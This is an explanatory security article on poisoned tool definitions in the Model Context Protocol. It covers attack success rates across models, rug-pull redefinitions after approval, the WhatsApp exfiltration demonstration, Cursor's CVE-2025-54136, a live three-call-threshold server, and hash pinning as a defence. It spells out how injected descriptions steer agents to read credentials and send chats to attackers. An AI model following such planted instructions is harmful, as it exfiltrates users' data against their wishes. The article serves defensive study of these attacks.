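Each of these answers is defensible on its own. A library that rewrote or dropped descriptions would break honest tools, and users should be careful about what they install. But the answers from Microsoft and deepset depend on the same exception for trusted servers that weakens the MCP specification. They treat a server as trusted because somebody has connected it, but the attack consists of getting somebody to connect it. Users also have difficulty vetting a tool if the host doesn't show them its full description,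 as in the Cursor experiment. Since each supplier leaves the check to someone else, the model was the only component in the tests that assessed the requests in a description.

### Are more capable models easier to steer?

MCPTox concluded in August 2025 that more capable models are often more susceptible to dishonest tool definitions because they are better at following instructions. Across 20 model settings, the attacks succeeded 36.5% of the time on average. OpenAI's o1-mini did worst, at 72.8%. Models almost never explicitly refused, and even Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which refused most often, did so in less than 3% of cases. *Weighing the Envelope* restated the finding about capability in November 2026.

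Their evidence is stronger for reasoning than for model size. They tested four sizes of the Qwen3 model with its reasoning mode on and off, and reasoning raised the success rate by 22 to 35 percentage points at every size. Size had no consistent effect. With reasoning on, the rates were 41.8% for the 8-billion-parameter model, 27.1% for 14 billion, 58.5% for 32 billion and 50.6% for 235 billion. Microsoft's Phi-4, a small model, scored 70.2%, while the much more capable Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 34.3%.

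The 2026 results don't support the claim as a general rule. In the cross-framework study, attacks succeeded less than 2% of the time against Anthropic's newest models, compared with 12.5% for the older Haiku 4.5 and 14.5% for Sonnet 4.5. For Mistral, the success rate rose from 21.6% for Large 2 to 43.7% for Large 3, while the smaller Ministral 3 was safer than Large 3, at 34.3%. The WebMCP tests were also mixed. Poisoned descriptions worked on Claude 3.5 Sonnet 75% of the time and on Claude Opus 4.6 38% of the time, but OpenAI's rate rose slightly, from 72% for GPT-4o to 78% for GPT-5.4.

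Capability may have two opposing effects. A weak model may often ignore a poisoned description because it can't follow a complicated condition, which would explain why GPT-3.5 Turbo scored only 14.9% in MCPTox. A stronger model can follow the condition, so it is vulnerable unless its developer has also trained it to recognize the attack. Shaikh and Montaruli similarly attribute the differences mainly to each provider's investment in safety training. However, they have no direct evidence of how the companies trained their models, and they acknowledge that some models may have seen similar published attacks during training.

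A model can also score low because it uses the tools poorly. DeepSeek-R1 scored 70.9% in MCPTox and 3.6% in the cross-framework study. The gap is large, but the figures aren't directly comparable because the tests used different attacks and different criteria for success. Shaikh and Montaruli did not measure how well each model completed its task without an attack, so their results can't distinguish a model that resisted the attacks from one that used the tools poorly.

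### Will better training solve the problem?

The results for Fable 5 strongly support the optimistic case. If training can reduce the attack success rate to 0.4%, perhaps the next few models will stop the remaining attacks and make elaborate checks on definitions unnecessary. Anthropic also reported in June 2026 that Mythos 5, a version of the same model, had achieved the best result yet on an outside company's prompt injection benchmark. Developers are automating the search for weaknesses too. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes using reinforcement learning to find attacks on the company's browser agent before criminals do.

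Yet OpenAI has said that prompt injection, much like scams aimed at people, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" (Fortune, 2025).

*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) suggests why this might be so. Whether an action is appropriate depends on facts about the situation, such as who asked for it and whether they had permission. An attacker can make a false claim that would justify the action if it were true. An agent that can't check such claims will sometimes be fooled if it accepts them, and will sometimes refuse legitimate requests if it rejects them.

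The argument applies to tool definitions. An honest description may truthfully say that the model has to read a configuration file before using the tool, and a dishonest description can use the same sentence. Even a skilled reader can't tell them apart from the text, because the difference is in what the server does with the file.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian call their argument informal, and it rules out less than their title suggests. It shows that a fixed policy can't stop every attack without blocking some honest requests, but not that the failure rate must stay high. The argument is also weak if the agent can verify the claim or has no access to anything sensitive.

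Their experiments are more worrying for anyone who relies on training to prevent prompt injection. They tested a version of Meta's Llama model given extra training against such attacks. The user asked only for a summary of some emails, one of which falsely claimed that the assistant had permission to send a reply. The model with the extra training sent a reply in 88.2% of cases, compared with 54.0% for the original. The researchers suggest that the training may have taught the model to resist familiar attack phrases without improving its judgment about permission.

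They also tested an email assistant with an automated attacker that adapted its approach, which succeeded 96.7% of the time, compared with less than 1% for fixed attacks. This matters for the 0.4% because Shaikh and Montaruli used the same 45 scenarios on every model and based them on published techniques. Someone targeting Fable 5 would have no reason to limit themselves to those scenarios. *A2M* (Gao, 2026) likewise reports that tool metadata and outputs optimized against one model hijacked it most of the time, but were less effective on other models.

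### What a small failure rate means in practice

Even against fixed attacks, a small success rate can add up. If each poisoned definition independently has probability *p* of steering the agent, the probability that at least one of *n* succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 0.4%, an agent that meets 100 poisoned definitions has a 33% chance of falling for at least one. At Opus 4.8's 1.5%, the chance is 78%. At Nova Pro's 49.7%, just four definitions raise the chance above 90%.

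This calculation is only a rough guide. Two successes in 465 cells are too few to estimate the rate precisely, and even if the cells were independent, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.05% to 1.5%. The *n* also counts only poisoned definitions, which most users may never encounter. A census of published servers found no overt poisoning.

Repeated attempts are not really independent either. In the cross-framework study, 93.5% of cells gave the same result when rerun, which suggests that a given wording tends to either work consistently on a given model or fail consistently. VentureBeat reported that, in Anthropic's tests without extra safeguards, a prompt injection against Claude Opus 4.6 operating a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt and 78.6% of the time by the 200th. If the attempts had been independent, at least one would almost certainly have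 succeeded long before the 200th.

Loading the same ineffective definition every day adds little risk for the user of a single agent. An attacker still has reason to look for an effective wording, because it will probably work on many people who use the same model and host. Even at a flat success rate of 0.4%, a poisoned server with 100,000 users would compromise about 400 of them.

The same tests of Opus 4.6 included a constrained coding environment, where the attack failed in all 200 attempts. The limits on what an agent can do may therefore matter as much as its ability to spot a lie. Lee and colleagues tested this directly in their WebMCP study by restricting which inputs a third-party tool could receive. The restriction cut the average success rate of poisoned descriptions from 59% to 0%. The agent still called the malicious tool in most attempts, but no data reached the attacker. They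 tried the restriction only in a simulated setup with four kinds of task, so it is still unknown how much it would hinder honest tools on real websites.

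## How a client learns that the tool list has changed

Nearly all the tests described so far used definitions that were hostile from the start and stayed the same. When a server changes its definitions later, a client can find out from a notification, if the server sends one, or by fetching the list again, and neither involves the user.

### Why tool lists change

Tool lists change when developers add features, retire old ones, or correct descriptions, as Anthropic did with web search. BigCommerce, whose software runs online shops, says its MCP server may also return a different list from one request to the next because someone has changed the caller's permissions, the configuration, or a feature flag, which turns a function on or off without a new release.

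Some servers change their tool lists to save space in the model's context. Such a server may start with one tool for finding other tools and add the rest when the agent asks for them. Prime Video built an internal system like this, according to the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF). A thread on Cursor's forum, *MCP: notifications/tools/list_changed not acted on mid-session*, describes two similar designs. One server offers only a login tool until the user has signed in, and the other checks what kind of software project is open and adds tools to suit it.

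### The messages in order

Suppose the operator of the demonstration server rewords the description of `add`. Under the July 2026 revision, a client that wants to hear about such changes exchanges these messages with the server:

1. The client can ask for the server's capabilities with a `server/discover` request. A server that will announce changes includes `listChanged: true` under its tools capability.
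2. The client sends `subscriptions/listen` with `toolsListChanged` set to true. The response is a stream that stays open.
3. The server's first message on the stream confirms which kinds of notification it will send, leaving out any that it doesn't support.
4. The operator rewords the description, and the server sends `notifications/tools/list_changed`.
5. The client sends a new `tools/list` request, and the server returns its current definitions.
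6. The host puts the new definitions in the model's context in place of the old ones.

The protocol has no step between 5 and 6 for approving the new text. The model is also unlikely to detect the change. If the host builds each prompt from the current list, the prompt no longer contains the old description.

### What the July 2026 revision changed

Steps 2 and 3 are new. Previously, the client and server agreed on their capabilities in an opening handshake, and that agreement held for the whole connection. Hefner and Roth (2025) proposed in *Make MCP Stateless* to remove the handshake so that any copy of a server could answer any request. Long-lived streams remain, but only for clients that ask for them. According to the *Subscriptions* page of the Model Context Protocol specification, a server must not send any type of notification that the client hasn't requested. A client that never subscribes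 therefore gets no notification when the tool list changes.

Many clients and servers have trouble keeping such streams open, which is one reason why McCaffrey (2026), in *TTL for List Results*, proposed a second mechanism based on time. Every complete response to `tools/list` must now include two extra fields:

- `ttlMs` is the number of milliseconds for which the client may treat the list as fresh. TTL stands for "time to live".
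- `cacheScope` is either `public`, meaning that anyone may store the list and pass it on to any user, or `private`, meaning that a stored copy may serve only requests with the same authorization.

The rule for freshness in Model Context Protocol's *Caching* (2026) is a single comparison. The client notes the time at which it received the list, and the list is fresh while

```
now < t_received + ttlMs
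```

Once the `ttlMs` period ends, the list is stale, and the client should fetch it again the next time it needs the list. A notification makes the list stale immediately, even if time remains. The two mechanisms are meant to work together, but a server can use `ttlMs` alone.

`ttlMs` is only a hint, so a server may change its tools before the time is up, and a client may ignore the field or keep using a stale list if it can't reach the server. According to Model Context Protocol's *Caching hints*, the official Python kit sets `ttlMs` to 0 and `cacheScope` to `private` unless the developer chooses otherwise. A list sent with these defaults is stale as soon as it arrives, so a client may fetch it again every time it needs it.

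Servers should also return their tools in the same order each time if nothing has changed. This saves money because model providers can reuse their processing of a prompt's opening text when it is identical to that of an earlier prompt, and reordering the tools would change that text. A consistent order also makes two copies of a list easier to compare.

### Which callers may get different lists

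Under the earlier rules, a tool list could change during a connection, and a server could give each connection its own version. *Sessionless MCP via Explicit State Handles* (Alexander, 2026) proposed ending this by removing sessions, the protocol's way of grouping a series of requests.

The motive for removing sessions was mostly practical. Hosts used them differently. ChatGPT opened a new session for every tool call, while most desktop applications kept one open for as long as they were running. Sessions also made tool lists hard to reuse. A host running 20 subagents with access to 5 servers had to fetch 100 lists, because any list might depend on the session. Without sessions, it can fetch 5 lists and share them among the subagents.

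The July revision adopted the proposal. A tool list must not vary by connection or "as a side effect of other requests on the connection", but it may vary with the authorization the caller presents.

| Selective answer | Status since July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Two connections with the same credentials get different lists at the same moment | Forbidden |
| A call to `connect_database` makes a `query` tool appear | Forbidden |
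| An administrator gets a deletion tool that other staff don't | Allowed |
| Customers on a more expensive plan get more tools | Allowed |
| Everyone gets a new list after the operator updates the server | Allowed |
| One customer's credentials bring back a different description of `add` | Apparently allowed |

A server that relied on the `connect_database` design now has to list `query` from the start. `connect_database` returns an identifier that `query` takes as an input, and a call to `query` without a valid identifier fails. The login design still works if signing in gives the client a new credential to send with later requests, but not if the server only remembers that someone has logged in. Prime Video's system depended on the session header that the revision removed.

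The ban on side effects also seems to prohibit an example in the official Python kit's guide to change notifications, also titled *Subscriptions*. Calling the sample server's `enable_reports` tool adds another tool and notifies subscribers. The new tool appears for every caller, so the list doesn't vary by connection, but it does change as a side effect of a request. The rule may be narrower than its wording suggests; if not, the example breaks it.

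The rule in the last row of the table matters most for anyone reviewing a server. The specification permits the list to vary by caller, and its example is a server that leaves out tools the caller has no right to use. But the rule doesn't require a tool that appears in two callers' lists to have the same definition in both. A reviewer who fetches the list with one account therefore can't assume that other customers get the same text.

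It is also hard to prove that a server has broken the rule against varying its tool list by connection. A researcher could open two connections with the same credentials and compare the lists, but they might differ only because the operator changed the tools between the two requests, which is allowed.

A shared gateway, through which all of a company's agents reach outside servers, can narrow these differences. If a server marks its list `public`, the gateway may store one copy and give everybody the same definitions. But a bad definition then also reaches everybody until the copy expires. If a server marks a list `public` when its contents depend on the caller, the gateway may show one user's tools to another. The specification warns servers not to rely on `cacheScope` for access control.

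### What the notification leaves out

Apart from a version label for the message format, this is the whole notification:

```json
{
  "method": "notifications/tools/list_changed",
  "params": {
    "_meta": { "io.modelcontextprotocol/subscriptionId": 1 }
  }
}
```

The number identifies the subscription. The message doesn't name the tool that changed or indicate whether the operator added a tool, removed one or rewrote a description. To find out, a client has to keep the old list and compare it with the new one.

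Long lists make the comparison harder because a server can send them in pages, each with its own `ttlMs`. MCP doesn't guarantee that the pages are consistent. If the tools change between two page requests, the client may see the same tool twice or miss one. A client that needs a consistent copy should start again from the first page.

Only servers that have declared `listChanged` SHOULD send the notification when their tool list changes, but this is not a requirement. A server that hasn't declared it may still change its tools. Any `tools/list` response can therefore contain a new definition, whether or not a notification came before it.

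It is also unclear whether rewording a tool's description requires a notification. The specification calls for one when "the list of available tools changes", which could mean only when tools are added or removed. GitLab's *Implement MCP List Changed Notification handler endpoint*, a plan for the company's own server, also includes modified definitions, but another developer could reasonably read the specification more narrowly.

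Honest servers can fail to deliver notifications too. Large services run several copies of a server, and by default each copy built with the Python kit sends notifications only to its own subscribers. If a client's stream goes to copy A and the change happens on copy B, the client isn't notified, and neither copy reports an error. The kit's guide advises developers either to connect the copies or to turn notifications off. Servers built with the kit also don't save notifications for disconnected clients, which must subscribe again and refetch the list.

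A client that has heard nothing therefore can't conclude that nothing has changed.

### Whether a change requires new approval

Neither the July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol nor the current draft of the tools page on its official site requires a client to ask for approval again when a tool's definition changes. The November 2025 revision presumably didn't either, because the maintainers' list of changes since then doesn't mention removing such a rule.

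The principle that users should understand a tool before authorizing it implies, if read strictly, that an approval lapses when the tool's definition changes. But the specification doesn't say this explicitly, and its rules on notifications and caching are about keeping the client's copy current. A client can follow all of those rules by replacing an approved definition with one the user has never read.

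The recommendation that a human should be able to refuse any call helps only a little. A user who confirms each call to `add` can refuse after the tool's description changes, but the protocol doesn't require the host to tell the user about the change.

### A change with a ten-minute `ttlMs`

Suppose several clients fetch the tool list at 12:00, and the server sets `ttlMs` to 600,000 (ten minutes). The operator rewrites the description of `add` at 12:04. Each user asks for a sum at 12:07 and another at 12:12, closes the application at 12:30, and reopens it at 9:00 the next morning.

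| Client | Description in use at 12:07 | Description in use at 12:12 | First fetch of the new description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subscribes, and fetches when notified | New | New | 12:04 |
| Checks `ttlMs` whenever it needs the list | Old | New | 12:12 |
| Polls about every ten minutes | Old | New | Shortly after 12:10 |
| Never refreshes while running | Old | Old | 9:00 the next day |

If the notification is lost, the subscribed client learns of the change no sooner than the client that only checks `ttlMs`, provided it checks `ttlMs` too. Both wait until 12:12 because an expired list doesn't trigger a fetch by itself. The longest delay is ten minutes plus the time until the client next needs the list.

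The specification advises against using `ttlMs` as a timer for polling. Clients that poll anyway must randomize their timing, so that they don't all send requests at once, and must wait longer between attempts when requests fail.

At 12:07, three of the four clients call `add` based on the old description. If the operator has also renamed the tool or added a required input, the call will probably fail, and the specification allows the client to fetch the list early after such an error. If only the wording has changed, the call succeeds and the client has no sign that its copy is out of date.

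The operator might also restore the old description at 12:09. The subscribed client would have used the new one for five minutes, and the other three would never have received it. Anyone who fetched the list afterwards would get the original text. So clients can receive different sequences of descriptions for the same tool even when the server gives every caller the same answer at any moment.

The server chooses the value of `ttlMs`, so a careless or malicious operator could set it to a year. McCaffrey considers the risk minimal because clients can ignore the hint. A long `ttlMs` may even benefit a user who has approved a sound definition, since it delays any replacement, but it also delays corrections to a harmful description.

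### Which clients refresh their lists

When Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, receives the notification, it fetches the updated list from the server without the user having to reconnect, according to its documentation. When it runs without a user present, it refreshes only the tools and not the other things a server can offer. If the fetch fails, it keeps the old tools until a later fetch succeeds.

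With servers on the July revision, Claude Code holds a notification stream open and reopens it if it closes, within limits. If the stream keeps closing within 10 seconds, Claude Code tries three more times and then gives up for that connection. If the stream lasts longer but still keeps closing, as is common with some cloud hosting, Claude Code reopens it five times in an hour and then waits about six hours. Until the stream reopens, the user keeps the last tools Claude Code fetched. In the example above, a client without an open stream could miss the 12:04 change for the rest of the afternoon.

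Claude Code also has an optional cache that can start a session with a tool list saved from an earlier one. Claude Code then connects to the server only when the model first calls one of the server's tools, so the model may choose a tool based on its saved description. The cache is off by default, except for accounts in a gradual rollout.

The code editor Zed added automatic reloading in a change titled *Add support for MCP tools/list_changed notification*. Before that, Zed recognized the notification but did nothing when one arrived.

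The evidence about Cursor comes from its support forum and is less current. In a thread from early 2026, *Doubts regarding the capabalities negotiations*, a respondent acknowledged that Cursor did not fully support the notification and suggested editing its MCP settings file, which forces it to reconnect and refresh its tools. A user answered that this was unnecessary because the server's log showed Cursor polling for changes. In the later forum thread about Cursor's command-line version, a user reported that it ignored the notification until they restarted the session. That thread also contains a report of the same fault in Claude Code, whose documentation now describes the refresh.

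ChatGPT deliberately does not update published apps this way. In *How to surface mcp server updates for an existing plugin*, the developer jbrodriguez changed one tool description after OpenAI had approved a plugin, but neither reconnecting nor reinstalling it brought in the new text. The reply on OpenAI's forum explained that ChatGPT uses a stored copy of the definitions that OpenAI reviewed. In *MCP App updates / notification*, a reply to Shay-NoodleSeed describes the copy as "frozen" until an administrator refreshes and republishes the app.

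In ChatGPT's developer mode, which is for building and testing apps, the user can fetch new tools and descriptions by pressing a refresh control in the settings, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Developer mode*.

Freezing the definitions stops a server from suddenly changing what the model reads, but the server's code can still change while ChatGPT is using the old definitions. Shay-NoodleSeed complained that after an update an app may stop working for existing users, and that many of them assume it is broken when they only need to reconnect.

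## Redefinition after the user has approved a tool

A rug pull is a malicious change to a tool's definition after the user has approved it. Invariant Labs introduced the term to MCP in April 2025. *ETDI* (Bhatt, Narajala and Habler, 2025), a proposal for securing MCP's tool definitions, also applies the term to an approved tool whose code becomes malicious while its description stays the same.

### From an honest definition to a harmful call

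Rashidi (2026), in *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol*, built a small example around a tool called `list_dir`. On a host that asks for approval once per server, the attack would run like this:

1. The server offers an honest definition, in which `list_dir` takes a folder and returns the names of the files in it.
2. The user sees this definition and approves the server.
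3. The host saves the permission under the server's name so that it doesn't have to ask again.
4. The client fetches the tool list again. The tool's name and inputs are the same, but its description now also instructs the model to read a file of cloud credentials and pass the contents to another tool on the server.
5. The user asks for a list of files. The model follows the new description, and the host allows both calls under the old permission.

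Until step 4, the user has no way to tell this server from an honest one.

Rashidi ran steps 1 and 4 with a working client and server and, as the specification suggests, nothing forced a new approval. The result was the same with three Python server libraries, although two of them belong to the same official kit. Rashidi wrote the client, so the test doesn't show how commercial hosts handle the change.

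A simple keyword filter flagged the new description, and anyone who read it would have seen the instruction in plain English. The attack relies on nobody checking the description again after the user approves the tool.

### The WhatsApp demonstration

Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025) describes an attack on an agent connected to two servers. One was trusted and could read and send the user's WhatsApp messages. The researchers controlled the other, whose only tool returned a random fact of the day.

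On the first launch, the fact tool had an innocent description, which is what a user would see when installing it. From the second launch on, the server sent a different description under the same name. The new description contained a false claim that WhatsApp messages had to go through a proxy, and instructions for the model to send them to the attacker's phone number with the user's chats attached. If the agent had already fetched the chats, the next message the user asked it to send would go to the attacker along with those chats.

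As in the earlier email experiment, the agent never had to call the malicious tool. It sent the chats through WhatsApp itself, using a tool the user had good reason to trust. Invariant Labs points out that sandboxing the malicious server would not have helped, since the attack depends only on the model reading the description.

Cursor and Claude Desktop both asked the user to confirm each call, so the user still had a chance to catch the attack. But the dialog identified the recipient only by phone number, which is hard to check for someone who relies on a contact list. The message appeared to be just "Hi" because a long run of spaces pushed the stolen chats far to the right, and Cursor's interface hid the scrollbar.

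Invariant Labs gave no success rate. In *MCPSECBENCH*, Yang, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested a server that behaved well at first and then began stealing data, with 15 runs on each of three platforms. The attack succeeded in 14 runs on Claude Desktop, 14 on Cursor and 11 on OpenAI's platform with GPT-4.1. Two add-on defences reduced the rate to zero on Claude Desktop but did not reduce it on OpenAI's platform, where the attack succeeded in 12 runs with one defence and 14 with the other.

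These rates are weak evidence about changed descriptions alone, because the server changed its behavior as well as its tool descriptions. The test may also have been rather artificial. In the one exchange that Yang and colleagues reproduce, the user asks for a weather forecast for a file called README.md, and Claude refuses because that isn't a city. The results may partly reflect how readily each model complied with a strange request.

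### What the approval is attached to

The host attaches the user's approval to a tool's name, and the supplier can change the content behind that name. The same fault let the `add` tool start storing notes.

Bhatt and colleagues found in June 2025 that clients typically don't fetch and check a tool's complete definition again before each call. If the name or version string stays the same, nothing prompts the client to ask for approval again, and users are unlikely to re-examine a tool they think they have already vetted.

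In one example, a tool called "Daily Wallpaper v1.0" has permission to use the internet and change the desktop picture. Weeks later, the server's operator, or someone who has broken into the server, alters the tool so that it also searches the user's documents for financial keywords and uploads the matching files. The tool is still labelled v1.0, so the client doesn't ask for approval again.

A host could attach an approval to any of four things:

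| Approval attached to | What would trigger a new prompt | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Server name | A server with a new name | Any tool that the server adds or rewrites; another server using the same name |
| Tool name | A new or renamed tool | A new description, schema or annotation under the old name |
| Tool name and version string | A new version number | Any change for which the supplier keeps the old number |
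| Full definition | Any change to the definition, however small | A change in the tool's code alone; a change to another tool's definition |

The first option is the server-wide approval described earlier, which also covers tools that don't exist yet. *Attested Tool-Server Admission* (2026), a proposal for vetting servers before a host connects to them, adds that checking the server's security certificate doesn't solve this, because a malicious site can have a valid certificate for its own address.

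Version strings are useful when the supplier is honest and careful, but a malicious supplier can change a tool without changing its version number, as in the wallpaper example. The client would also have to get the number from somewhere else, because MCP's standard tool format has no field for it.

Bhatt and colleagues propose a scheme based on signed definitions, in which the client checks both the version number and the content. The client asks the user to approve the tool again if the version number goes up or if the content changes under the same number.

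In their simplified pseudo-code, however, when the version number goes down, the client logs a warning and applies whatever policy its developers have chosen for older versions. Unless that policy blocks the tool, the client then saves the content it has just received as approved. A malicious supplier could therefore give a rewritten definition a lower version number, such as 0.9, and avoid the prompt. Comparing the content every time, whatever the version number, would prevent this.

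Tying approval to the full definition is the strictest of the four options, but it could still miss the wallpaper attack, in which the supplier doesn't need to change the definition. It would also miss the WhatsApp attack if the host compared definitions only when the model called a tool, because the WhatsApp tool's definition never changed and the model never called the fact tool. To catch that attack, the host has to compare every definition when the list arrives, before the model reads any of them.

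#### Hosts that never ask

In *When Neither Side Confirms*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) traced how 41 open-source hosts and agent software kits handle an ordinary MCP tool call. By default, 32 of them have no approval step, including 16 of the 25 finished applications. Only seven ask the user before ordinary calls. One uses a language model to decide, and OpenAI's Codex CLI goes by the tool's annotations. On the 32 hosts without an approval step, the user's only decision may be whether to connect the server. A better record of approved definitions would not protect those users unless the host also acted on a mismatch.

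Changes to a tool's annotations also create a risk. Visual Studio Code normally asks before a call but skips the prompt for tools marked as read-only, and Codex CLI skips it for tools marked as both read-only and non-destructive. If these hosts apply new annotations whenever they refresh the tool list, a server could turn off a prompt the user was relying on without changing the tool's description.

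### The Cursor flaw CVE-2025-54136

*CVE-2025-54136* (Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu, 2025), a report from the security company Check Point, describes the same fault in a released product, Cursor. The fault is in the configuration that starts a server rather than in a tool's description.

A software project can include a file that lists MCP servers for Cursor to run. Each entry has a name, a command to execute on the user's machine, and the command's arguments. When a user opened a project with a new entry, Cursor asked for approval and saved the answer under the entry's name. It didn't check whether the command or its arguments later changed.

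Someone with write access to a shared project could therefore add an entry with a harmless command, such as one that prints a line of text, and wait for a colleague to approve it. The attacker could then replace the command, and Cursor would run the new one without asking when the colleague next synchronized or reopened the project. In Check Point's demonstration, the replacement gave the researchers remote access to the machine, and Cursor ran it every time the user opened the project.

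Cursor's advisory, quoted in The Hacker News' *Cursor AI Code Editor Vulnerability* (2025), confirms the account. MITRE's public record of the flaw, *Cursor's Modification of MCP Server Definitions Bypasses Manual Re-approvals* (2025), contains the same text. According to the record, the flaw affected version 1.2.4 and earlier, and an attacker who could write files on the victim's machine could exploit it without access to a shared project. Its severity score was 7.2 out of 10. In early August 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA listed no known exploitation of the flaw.

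Check Point reported the problem on 16 July 2025, and Cursor released version 1.3 on 29 July. Before the fix, Cursor checked only that the user had approved an entry's name, then ran whatever command the entry contained. Since the fix, any change to an entry, even an added space, triggers an approval prompt. The release notes didn't mention the flaw, so this account of the new rule comes from Check Point's tests.

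Cursor ran the command itself, so the attack didn't have to mislead a model. The fix covers only changes to the configuration. In the WhatsApp demonstration, the same command could start the malicious server on both launches, so the configuration entry would be identical and the new rule would not trigger a prompt. Detecting a change in what the server sends requires a separate check once it is running.

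### Changes between the decision and the call

A definition can also change while the user is still deciding. This is a "time-of-check to time-of-use" fault, meaning that a program acts on something that has changed since the program checked it. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) cites research that found this fault in ten open-source browser agents, in which a web page can change between the agent's plan and its action.

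For example, suppose a payment tool takes an amount in cents:

1. The user asks the agent to pay a bill of $50. The model prepares a call with the amount 5000, and the host asks the user to approve it.
2. While the prompt is on the screen, the server's operator changes the tool to take amounts in dollars and updates the description accordingly.
3. The user approves the call.
4. The server receives the number 5000 and pays $5,000.

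Nobody in this example is malicious. The tool name and the amount are what the user approved, but the meaning of the amount has changed. Even an honest server can't detect the mismatch, because the call doesn't identify which definition the model used.

If the client learns of the change during step 2, the host could withdraw the prompt and start again. MCP doesn't require this.

*Loopjacking* (2026), a paper on attacks against human approval, recommends a second check immediately before an action takes effect. The software should reconstruct the complete operation and compare it with the one the user approved. Matching the call's identifier isn't enough, since another part of the program may have replaced the arguments after approval. If the operations differ materially, the software should reject the new one or ask again. It should also invalidate each approval as it acts, so that nobody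 can replay it.

For an MCP host, the complete operation should include the tool's definition as well as the arguments. However, the host can compare only the definitions it has received, so a stale copy would pass the check. Fetching the list again just before the call would reduce the gap between the check and the call to a fraction of a second, but the server could still change between answering the two requests. A malicious server could also return the approved definition and then do something else when the tool is called.

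How long a user is exposed depends mainly on the type of approval. If the host asks before every call, there are usually only a few seconds in which the definition can change unnoticed, and new wording can't alter the arguments because the model has already prepared them. If the host remembers the approval, the user is exposed for as long as the permission lasts, and the model prepares every later call from whatever definition is current.

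### Why an attacker would wait

A malicious server can sometimes do its harm from the first day, without waiting to change a tool's definition after approval. If the host never shows tool descriptions to the user and nobody else reviews them, waiting does not help the attacker get past installation.

An attacker may not need a server. In a second WhatsApp experiment, Invariant Labs put the instructions in an ordinary message to the victim, and the agent leaked the victim's contacts after reading it. This attack was slightly harder than one using a tool description. The researchers suggest that models may give less weight to text in a tool's results, which also appears less prominently in the model's context.

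When people check tools before using them, an attacker can benefit from waiting to change a tool's description. Luca Beurer-Kellner, one of the researchers behind the WhatsApp demonstration, addresses the objection that few people would install a server with an obviously malicious description on the personal site lbeurerkellner. Many might install a useful tool whose supplier rewrites the description weeks later. By then the tool has users, and anyone who reviewed it at the start saw only the honest text.

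Invariant Labs also notes that an attacker could have the server send the malicious description only for a short period or only to a particular group, which would make the attack hard to trace.

The objection also applies only if the supplier was malicious from the start. An attacker who breaks into an honest company's server had no earlier chance to attack, and immediately gains every permission users have given the server.

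Invariant Labs compares the rug pull to attacks on the Python Package Index, a public software collection where someone can publish a package and later add harmful code to it. A remote MCP server is worse in one respect, because its operator can change it for everyone at once, while the user of a package may be able to stay on an old version.

An attacker can also delay the harm without changing the definition. Trail of Bits' *How MCP servers can steal your conversation history* (2025) describes a tool whose description tells the model to wait for a common phrase, such as "thank you", before forwarding the conversation to the attacker. The trigger could also be sensitive material in the chat, such as a password-like key. Until the trigger appears, a user watching the agent sees nothing unusual. However, a reviewer can read the malicious text from the start, whereas a rug pull adds it later,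 so a rug pull is most useful against people who read descriptions carefully but only once.

Redefining a tool after approval takes the attacker more work than offering a malicious one from the start, since someone has to build a tool that people want and run it honestly for a while. It may also leave better evidence, because anyone who saved the original definition can prove that the supplier changed it.

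### Malicious redefinition outside research

Most of the evidence for rug pulls comes from researchers attacking their own systems. Shen and colleagues include the attack in their catalogue of MCP threats, which lists only threats that somebody has carried out, but a laboratory demonstration counts.

At least one attempt outside research is on record. *Deadbugz* (Fogel, 2026), a report for the company Pillar Security, describes a server called `productivity-suite` that offered one tool for formatting text and another for summarizing it. The server counted each client's tool calls. After the third, the text it returned also included instructions for the model to look for login keys, cloud credentials and the user's command history, and to hide the search from the user.

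Pillar's researchers triggered the change on the live server by sending three harmless requests, then matched it to the server's published source code. In the code, the change affects both the tool descriptions and the server's prompts, which are ready-made instructions that MCP servers can offer alongside tools. Pillar's published captures from the live server show the prompts.

The three-call threshold helped hide the change from reviewers. A reviewer who connected to the server, read the definitions and tried each tool once would have made only two calls and seen nothing suspicious. In ordinary use, an agent could pass the threshold within minutes. A client that refreshed its tool list could then receive the change in the middle of a session.

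The attempt seems to have had little success, and Fogel names no victims. On 10 August 2026, a single GitHub account submitted 23 proposed changes to unrelated software projects in 74 minutes. Seventeen would have added the remote server to a project's MCP configuration, four pointed to a hidden program on the user's machine, and two were directory listings. When Pillar reviewed them, the projects had closed 19, and four were still open. None had been accepted through GitHub's usual process, although a developer could have copied a change in by hand.

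Fogel mentions two similar earlier incidents, but both involved changes to code, and neither is a documented case of a changed tool description. In 2025, a counterfeit package called `postmark-mcp` attracted users before an update made it secretly copy their outgoing emails. Another package began as a working command tool and had users by the time an update added backdoors.

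## Pinning tool definitions with hashes

A host can catch a rug pull by pinning the tool definition, which means recording the version a user approved and comparing every later version with it. The record is usually a digest, a short, fixed-length value that a hash function computes from the definition. In practice, any change to the text produces a different digest.

### Computing and checking the digest

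A server can write the same definition in JSON in many ways, because neither the order of an object's keys nor the spacing between them carries any meaning. A hash function works on the exact characters, so it would give each version a different digest. The client therefore begins by putting the definition in canonical form, which is a single agreed way of writing it. RFC 8785, an internet specification from 2020, defines such a form for JSON, usually abbreviated to JCS. It sorts the keys of every object, removes the spacing between elements and fixes one way of writing each number and special character. In that form, the definition of `add` is a single line:

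```json
{"annotations":{"openWorldHint":false,"readOnlyHint":true},"description":"Add two numbers.","inputSchema":{"properties":{"a":{"description":"First number","type":"integer"},"b":{"description":"Second number","type":"integer"}},"required":["a","b"],"type":"object"},"name":"add","title":"Adder"}
```

If T is the definition and C(T) its canonical form, the digest is

```
D = SHA-256(C(T))
```

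SHA-256 is a widely used hash function whose output is always 256 bits long. The client uses it as follows:

1. It fetches the tool list and finds T₀, the current definition of `add`.
2. It shows T₀ to the user. If the user approves, it computes the digest D₀ and stores it with the tool's name and the server's identity.
3. Whenever it fetches the list again, it computes the digest of the definition it has just received.
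4. If that digest equals D₀, the host gives the definition to the model. If not, the host withholds it and either blocks the tool or asks the user to approve the new version.

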